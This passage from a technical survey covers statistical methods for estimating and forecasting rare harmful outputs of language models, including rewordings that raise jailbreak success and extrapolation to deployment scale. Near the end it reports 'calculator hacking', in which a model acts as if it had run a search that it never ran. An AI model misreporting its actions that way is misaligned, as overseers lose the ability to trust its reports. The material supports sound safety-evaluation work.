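Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, but direct sampling confirmed that these rewordings are more dangerous. With 100 answers sampled for each of 100 requests, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

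The size of the largest jumps is less certain because it depends on the unverified low estimates. For Phi-4 and the first request, the estimated harmful rate for the reworded request is 300 million times the rate for the original. Even if all 10,000 direct answers to the original wording were harmless, they would only show that its harmful rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is a fifth of the reworded rate.

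Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst failure rate among new queries. If F(τ) is the fraction of queries with a failure rate of at most τ, the probability that the worst of N independent queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^N.

If 1% of queries exceed τ, the worst of 100 queries exceeds it with probability 63%. Measuring F on a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries gave accurate predictions for the remaining 70%.

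This is an easy test of prediction. With 25 rewordings per request, almost every request appears in both groups, so the new queries are mostly new wordings of requests already measured. Both groups also appear to use importance sampling estimates. If so, an error common to both would not show up. F comes directly from the measured queries, so it gives no probability to failure rates above the highest one measured.

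### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues point out that the smallest nonzero reference rate in Angell and colleagues' work is 10⁻⁴. Their own experiments use failures that are less realistic but whose rates they can verify down to 10⁻⁹. In most of them, a failure means that a chosen token appears somewhere in the answer. Even an ordinary answer without the token is informative, because the model computes the token's probability at every position. Adding up these probabilities until the token's first appearance gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. For the rarest events they reported, the reference rates had standard errors of about 1%.

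Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal's weights instead of choosing among a few settings. Each training step draws answers from the current copy of the model and changes its weights to increase a signal that accompanies failure, minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven. This resembles the reward training described earlier, whose optimum is an exponential tilt. The result here isn't an exact tilt, because the signal is the copy's own average log-probability of the chosen token, which changes as the copy trains.

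Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by the size of error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. For GPT-2 Small writing 50 tokens, with failure rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 draws kept 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Direct sampling would need 92 million draws for the same accuracy. Training each copy of the model took another 38,400 answers. When this training is included, the advantage falls to about 950 times less computing than direct sampling.

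The gains were smaller for failures that required three different words. When the words could come in any order, the method needed 196 times fewer draws than direct sampling for the rarest event (rate 3.7 × 10⁻⁶), but only 11 times less computing. For an event with a rate of 2.6 × 10⁻³, the method used about 60 times more computing than direct sampling because of training.

The test closest to harmful outputs used a simple profanity classifier that adds up per-token scores. For ten-token texts, the trained copies needed 64 draws on GPT-2 Small and 384 on the larger Gemma-2, while direct sampling needed about 35,000 and 47,000. A learned judge of harm would be harder to handle because no obvious training signal covers every kind of harmful answer.

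Yang and colleagues did not test Angell and colleagues' method, because it needs examples of the failure before it can build and choose proposals. Instead, they tested cross-entropy searches over simpler changes to the activations or logits. The searches helped on some short texts but gave no measurable gain for single-token events in 50-token texts.

### Mixing the logits of two models

A method from May 2026 mixes the original model with a less safe variant by taking a weighted average of their logits at every token. It measures the failure rate for mixtures that fail fairly often and extrapolates the trend to the original model, without using importance weights.

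Let θ be the share of the less safe variant, U, in the mixture. Averaging logits multiplies powers of the token probabilities, so each token has probability

P^(1−θ) U^θ / Z = P exp(θ log(U/P)) / Z,

where P and U are the token's probabilities under the two models and Z makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. For a whole answer, the product is

Q(y) = P(y) exp(θS(y)) / (Z₁Z₂…Z_m), with S(y) = log(U(y)/P(y)).

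This is almost an exponential tilt with the log-ratio of the two models as the score. A true tilt would divide every answer's weight by the same constant, exp(K(θ)), but here the divisor varies by answer because each Z depends on the tokens already written.

In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, suppose the variant starts with "Sure" half the time and then gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. At θ = ½, mixing token by token gives a harmful answer 4.6% of the time, while the true tilt gives one 2.8% of the time. The two agree at θ = 0 and θ = 1.

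The extrapolation relies on an observation that the logarithm of the failure rate is close to a straight line in θ as long as the rate is below about 50%. No theorem guarantees this. For a true tilt, the failure rate p_θ satisfies

log p_θ = log p + K_fail(θ) − K(θ),

where K_fail is the cumulant generating function of the score among real failures. The second derivatives of K_fail and K are variances, so the curve is straight only if the score varies as much among tilted failures as among all tilted answers. Mixing token by token doesn't even follow this formula exactly.

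In the example, the mixture's failure rates are 45% at θ = 1 and 4.6% at θ = ½. A straight line through their logarithms gives 0.46% at θ = 0, but the true rate is 0.1%. Extrapolating can also underestimate the rate. Suppose the original model fails in one way at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and in another at 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the variant makes only the first more common. Extrapolating would then give 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true total.

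The method's developers saw the trend in a single model with 4 billion parameters. They scored the method by how well it separated prompts on which the model sometimes complied from those on which it never did in 100,000 tries. This score measures ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too low. Using the mixture as a proposal would be more cautious, because its exact importance weight is exp(−θS) multiplied by the Z's, which doesn't rely on the trend.

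### Reallocating effort without changing the model

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues copies or removes unfinished answers while keeping each group's total probability the same. It does not use modified models.

Suppose the chatbot in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example starts 1,000 answers. About ten begin with "Sure" and have a combined probability of 0.01. The method copies these until there are 500, each with a probability of 0.00002, and cuts the "Sorry" answers to 500. About 50 of the "Sure" answers turn out harmful, which gives the correct estimate of 0.001.

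The relative error is about 34%, compared with 100% for direct sampling of 1,000 answers and 14% for the proposal that starts with "Sure" half the time. Most of the 34% comes from random variation in how many answers began with "Sure" before copying, which copying can't correct.

Liu and colleagues prove that the error for large samples has two sources. One is random variation in an answer's probability of turning out harmful as it continues, and the other is the difference in that probability between answers in the same group. Poorly chosen groups can therefore make the estimate less accurate than direct sampling.

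They compared the method with Angell and colleagues' method and with the twisted sequential Monte Carlo of Zhao and colleagues, which uses learned predictions of how each unfinished answer will end. In the first test, a small model continued a children's story, and a toxic continuation counted as a failure. Each run used 14,336 samples, and the figures summarise 40 runs. The last row is calculated from the formula for direct sampling.

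| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that gave zero | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 732 |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 747 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 751 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 4,085 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 752 |
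| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% | – |

Liu and colleagues emphasise how close each method's mean estimate is to the reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, but the means don't show which method is more accurate. The error is 35% for Angell and colleagues' method and 1% to 4% for the best weighted ensembles. However, the reference rate itself has a relative error of 28%, because it comes from about a million direct samples with only 13 failures. The means, each taken over 40 runs, add further uncertainty of about 25% of the reference rate for the best weighted ensemble and nearly 50% for Angell and colleagues' method.

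Grouping by activations early on and by toxicity score later reduced the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.2 compared with direct sampling, so 14,336 samples were as precise as about 31,000 direct samples. Both competing methods had a larger standard deviation than direct sampling would have had, but they were still more useful in a typical run because direct sampling would usually have returned zero. Even for the best method, the standard deviation exceeds the failure rate, so a single run gives little more than the rate's order of magnitude.

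The effective sample sizes don't reflect how widely the estimates varied. Random grouping had the highest effective sample size and the worst estimates. About 750 independent, equally weighted failures would give an error of around 4%, but the actual spread was between 150% and 320% of the mean. In the ensemble and twisted methods, many of the final answers share the same few beginnings, so they are not independent.

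The table uses the original version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, not the adaptive multilevel version mentioned earlier. Some of the same researchers released the adaptive version in August 2026 as a separate preprint, *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models*.

### The same method with two different track records

The second test used StrongREJECT requests and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Angell and colleagues had studied. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs of 1,024 samples for three of the categories that Liu and colleagues tested. The reference rates come from 10,000 direct samples.

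| | Disinformation | Hate and harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rate | 2.59% | 3.79% | 0.25% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.18 ± 0.54% | 0.79 ± 0.42% | 0 |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.79 ± 0.63% | 2.13 ± 0.72% | 0.57 ± 0.13% |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score | 1.77 ± 0.41% | 2.06 ± 1.18% | 0.40 ± 0.15% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 2.23 ± 0.52% | 3.19 ± 0.76% | 0.31 ± 0.07% |
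| Direct sampling (calculated spread) | ± 0.50% | ± 0.60% | ± 0.16% |

Here, the mean estimates from Angell and colleagues' method are wrong by 31%, 44% and 129%. But in their own plots, most estimates for the same model are close to the direct estimates.

The likely explanation is that the proposals in this test did not make harmful answers noticeably more common. Liu and colleagues spent 768 of the 1,024 samples on training the proposal and only 256 on the estimate. Harmful answers made up 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the proposal's draws in the three categories, about the same as under the original model or less. The effective sample sizes were 5.9, 4.7 and 1.0. By contrast, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from a proposal chosen using about 31 requests. The implementations may also differ, because Liu and colleagues describe the method as an iterative search, while Angell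 and colleagues choose once from a fixed grid.

These failures are also too common to show the value of a rare-event method. Direct sampling with the same budget would find about 27, 39 and 3 of them. The best weighted ensemble had effective sample sizes of 5.9, 6.0 and 1.6, and its estimates varied less than those from direct sampling only for illegal goods. Five runs are too few to measure that advantage precisely.

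### When the definition of harm widens

A developer may later decide that milder answers also count as harmful. Liu and colleagues simulated this by running each method for a strict toxicity threshold of 5 and reusing the same answers for lower thresholds. The rates are per 100,000 answers to another story prompt:

| Threshold | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues | Weighted ensemble |
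|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

At the lowest threshold, the two proposal methods miss about 60% of the failures, far more than the reference's own error of about 6%, although Liu and colleagues give no spreads for these estimates. They explain that the ideal proposal for the strict definition never produces answers that are harmless under that definition, so reweighting can't recover them. Real proposals still give such answers some probability, so their estimates are unbiased in principle, but a limited number of draws may contain too few of these answers.

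An exact exponential tilt would reduce this problem considerably because it also raises the probability of near misses. In the toy example, draws centred on a threshold of 30 still worked well for a threshold of 20. The loss in this test therefore comes from fitting the proposal closely to one definition of failure.

Weighted ensemble answers stay valid for any new definition of harm because they all come from the original model. But their accuracy depends on whether the old groups separate answers by their chance of the newly defined harm. If the old groups are unrelated to the new harm, they could perform like the random grouping in the first test, which had more than five times the variance of direct sampling.

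## How do per-prompt failure rates add up across a deployment?

We usually don't know the cumulant generating function K of a language model's harm score. But we can write down K for the total number of failures in a deployment if the queries are independent and we know each query's failure rate.

### Counting independent failures

Let pᵢ be the failure rate of query i, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability, and let the score S now be the number of failures among n queries. Adding up the K's of the separate yes-or-no verdicts gives

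K(θ) = Σ log(1 − pᵢ + pᵢe^θ).

*The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) surveys the properties of such counts. When the rates are small, K(θ) is close to μ(e^θ − 1), where μ is the sum of the rates. This expression is the K(θ) of a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the standard model for counts of rare events.

Suppose a million queries each fail with probability 10⁻⁶, so the expected number of failures is μ = 1, and we want the chance of 10 or more failures. The saddlepoint equation is e^θ = 10, which gives θ = 2.303 and w = 5.296. With the correction for whole-number counts, u = 0.9 × √10 = 2.846. The Lugannani–Rice formula gives 1.116 × 10⁻⁷, and the exact Poisson value is 1.114 × 10⁻⁷.

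Replacing the true count with a Poisson count changes this answer by only about 0.004%. Tang and Tang's general error bound is much weaker. It guarantees that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by less than 10⁻⁶, which is of little use here because the probability itself is a ninth of that.

When the rates differ between queries, a computer can still find the exact tail probability. But some exact algorithms are less accurate than the saddlepoint formula because their rounding errors are larger than the very small probabilities they compute. Peres, Lee and Keich (2020) avoid this in *Exactly computing the tail of the Poisson-Binomial Distribution* by tilting the distribution before the calculation and undoing the tilt afterwards.

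Known differences between the rates make a large number of failures less likely. If ten queries each fail with probability 10% and the rest never fail, the expected number of failures is still 1, but 10 failures require all ten queries to fail, which has probability 10⁻¹⁰. Tang and Tang cite a theorem of Hoeffding that, among independent queries with a given average rate, the number of failures is most spread out when the rates are equal. The figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ is therefore an upper limit for any known rates that add up to 1, as long as the queries are independent.

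### One unknown rate shared by every query

In practice, nobody knows the failure rate p exactly. Suppose a developer starts out regarding every value of p as equally likely, then tests n = 10⁶ queries and sees no failures. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np), so the developer's updated distribution for p is approximately exponential, with mean 1/n = 10⁻⁶.

The next million queries all share this one unknown p. Given p, the count is Poisson with mean λ = 10⁶p, and λ is exponential with mean 1. Averaging exp(λ(e^θ − 1)) over λ gives 1/(2 − e^θ), so

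K(θ) = −log(2 − e^θ), for e^θ < 2.

A count with this K is at least a with probability 2⁻ᵃ, so the chance of 10 or more failures is 1/1,024, or 9.8 × 10⁻⁴. That is nearly 9,000 times the earlier answer, although the expected number of failures is 1 in both cases.

With the new K, the saddlepoint formula gives 1.01 × 10⁻³, which is only about 3% too high. The factor of 9,000 comes from using the wrong K, which adds up the queries as if they were independent.

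The verdicts on any two queries have a correlation of only one in a million, but this dependence matters because every query shares the same failure rate. If each query instead had its own rate, drawn separately from the same exponential distribution, the count would again be Poisson.

More traffic doesn't average out uncertainty about a failure rate that all queries share. With 100 million queries, the expected number of failures is 100. The chance of at least 1,000 failures is about 10⁻⁶¹¹ if the rate is known and the queries are independent, but about 5 × 10⁻⁵ if they share the unknown rate. The chance of no failures rises from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1/101. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives a similar result for repeated attempts at benchmark problems. If success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, the average chance that k attempts all fail shrinks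 like a power of k, whereas for a single problem it shrinks exponentially.

### Where shared causes come from

A shared failure rate can also change during a deployment, because when a developer updates a model or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), the rate for every later query may change at once. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic and found that a rate typically varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. They note that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment complicate this comparison.

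Failures can also cause further failures. A user who finds a prompt that defeats the safety training may post it online, and others will try it. An AI agent may copy a harmful step from another agent's work. As a simple model, suppose that failures always come in batches of ten and that the expected number of failures is still 1. The number of batches is Poisson with mean 0.1, so K(θ) = 0.1(e^(10θ) − 1), and the chance of 10 or more failures is the chance of at least one batch:

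| How the failures arise (mean of 1) | No failures | 10 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at a known rate | 37% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| At one unknown rate shared by all queries | 50% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| In batches of ten | 90% | 9.5 × 10⁻² |

Dependence makes both clean periods and periods with many failures more common. A developer who sees nine clean periods out of ten might conclude that the system is safer than the independent one in the first row, even though both produce the same number of failures on average.

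Spreading queries over several models may not remove the dependence. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared the answers of 67 models to 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model with one shared cause, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted 2.1%. Wrong answers in mathematics aren't harmful outputs, and 17 cases are few, but the result suggests that a statistical model fitted to pairs can underestimate how often all the language models fail together.

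### Extrapolating from the worst queries

The calculations so far assume that the failure rates, or their distribution, are known. But a developer who has tested a thousand queries doesn't know the rates for the next million, and the highest of those may be far higher than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest rates using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

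They start by measuring the elicitation probability of every query in an evaluation set, then convert each one to a score:

ψ = −log(−log pᵢ).

The score rises with pᵢ and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. Let F̄(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores,

log F̄(ψ) = Aψ + B,

with A negative. Jones and colleagues estimate A and B by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores, then extend the line to rarer queries.

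For example, suppose the line puts the one-in-100 query at −log pᵢ = 20 and the one-in-1,000 query at −log pᵢ = 10. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then halves −log pᵢ:

| One query in | −log pᵢ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no harmful answers here, but a deployment of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one with about an 8% chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is asked.

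Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and the behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries above a set probability. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This last formula gives the chance that the count S is at least 1, assuming the answers are independent once the rates are fixed.

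The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, has a tail that is straight on this scale. To explain why the Gumbel should apply, Jones and colleagues point to scaling laws, the regular way in which a language model's average error falls with more training. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that −log pᵢ might fall in a similar way. This is an analogy, and the evidence for the straight line is mainly empirical.

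### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the answer. The researchers then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes only a single run of the tested model.

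The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a normal curve fitted to all the scores. Of these forecasts, 72% were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average. Larger evaluation sets helped, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders, compared with 2.5 for the normal curve.

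A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give away the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. Part of the improvement may come from the larger probabilities, which leave less room for error on a logarithmic scale. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own rare-event estimates as inputs to the forecast, as do Parulekar and Liu.

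These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic would require extrapolating by more than six.

### What each method assumes about the tail

The saddlepoint approximation requires K to be known and finite, and the tilted distribution to be close to normal. It needs no separate assumption about the shape of the tail beyond the data, because K already contains that information. Extreme value forecasting doesn't require K or a score that is a sum, but it assumes that the pattern among the highest observed scores continues beyond them.

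For the sum of ten exponential variables, a straight line through the true one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 points on a log-probability plot, extended to 30, gives a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 1.8 times too high. The saddlepoint formula is much closer, but it needs the exact cumulant generating function K, while a rough version of the line needs only about a thousand sampled sums.

For the chatbot with a rare second mode, the same construction at a threshold of 8 gives 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 1,300 times too low, because the two points describe only the ordinary mode. The saddlepoint formula was within 14% at this threshold, but only because K included the second mode. An estimate of K from the same few thousand conversations would also have omitted it.

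Extreme value theory does not by itself justify long extrapolations. de Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, notes that the classical limit describes the tail near a high threshold but is of limited value much further out without added assumptions about how fast the tail approaches its limiting shape. For a normal distribution, the error of the usual extrapolation doesn't become small even relative to the distance extrapolated. He proposes a different assumption that covers a wide range of tails, but it guarantees only a small relative error in the logarithm of the estimated probability. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a 10% error in the logarithm changes the estimate by a factor of about four. Cramér's theorem has the same limitation.

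### Later tests of the forecast

The main follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast that was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

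Jones and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with underestimates only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain the difference by splitting the error into three parts:

- **Noise in the top scores.** With ten scores and the standard way of assigning them ranks, this makes the forecast too high on average. The method treats the highest score among 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is usually rarer than that.
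- **Curvature.** If the tail falls off faster than an exponential, the forecast is too high, as with the toy sum. If the tail falls off more slowly, the forecast is too low.
- **Missing kinds of query.** If the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set lacks, the forecast is too low, possibly by a lot.

For each substance, one model wrote all the queries in the original test from a single instruction, so they probably included fewer unusual kinds of query than real traffic does.

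Extrapolation cannot recover information that the evaluation set lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They fine-tune it to make its worst scores fall on the line predicted from a small sample. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

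### When the mix of prompts changes

The overall failure rate, p, depends on how common each kind of prompt is as well as how often each kind fails, so even perfect estimates of the failure rate for each kind don't determine p. Suppose ordinary prompts fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ and hostile ones at 10⁻⁴. If 0.1% of prompts are hostile, p is 2 × 10⁻⁷. At 1%, p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, more than five times higher, although the model hasn't changed.

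Old results can be reweighted to fit the new mix. If D is the old distribution of prompts and D′ the new one, multiply each old verdict by D′(x)/D(x) and take the average. This is importance sampling with the old traffic as the proposal, and it is valid under three conditions:

1. Every kind of prompt that can cause a failure in the new traffic also occurred in the old traffic.
2. The failure rate of each prompt is the same as before, which requires the same model, system prompt, tools and judge.
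3. The ratio D′(x)/D(x) is known.

Developers rarely know the ratio for individual prompts, so they would have to use broad groups, such as "hostile" prompts. This also assumes that the mix of prompts within each group stays the same. Since rewording a request can change its failure rate by orders of magnitude, that assumption may fail even if the topics people ask about don't change.

Reweighting also shows how loosely a test limits the failure rates of rare groups. A test of a million prompts from the old mix with no failures supports an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on p. Only 1,000 of those prompts were hostile, so the hostile failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. If hostile prompts become ten times as common, the limit on p rises tenfold, to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

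For some test distributions, reweighting to real traffic is practically impossible. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts. They then use a splitting method to estimate how often the tested model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of the second model. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the estimates to compare models under the same conditions and caution against reading them as rates in deployment. Prompts generated this way have little in common with what people write, so the first condition fails.

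Williams and colleagues tested how much a change in the mix of prompts matters. They took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, had a new model write the next response, and used its rate of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

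GPT-5.4 was also run on conversations from its own deployment to find the cause of the large errors. Most of them remained even though the prompts now came from the right distribution, so the main problem was that the test environment differed from the real one. With a perfectly reproduced environment, the largest error from the change in prompts would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent traffic raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

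These results concern misbehaviour common enough to be counted. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and weighting the results to correct for it. This could make known kinds of failure measurable at much lower rates. But if a new model has abilities that no earlier conversation called for, there are no relevant examples to oversample.
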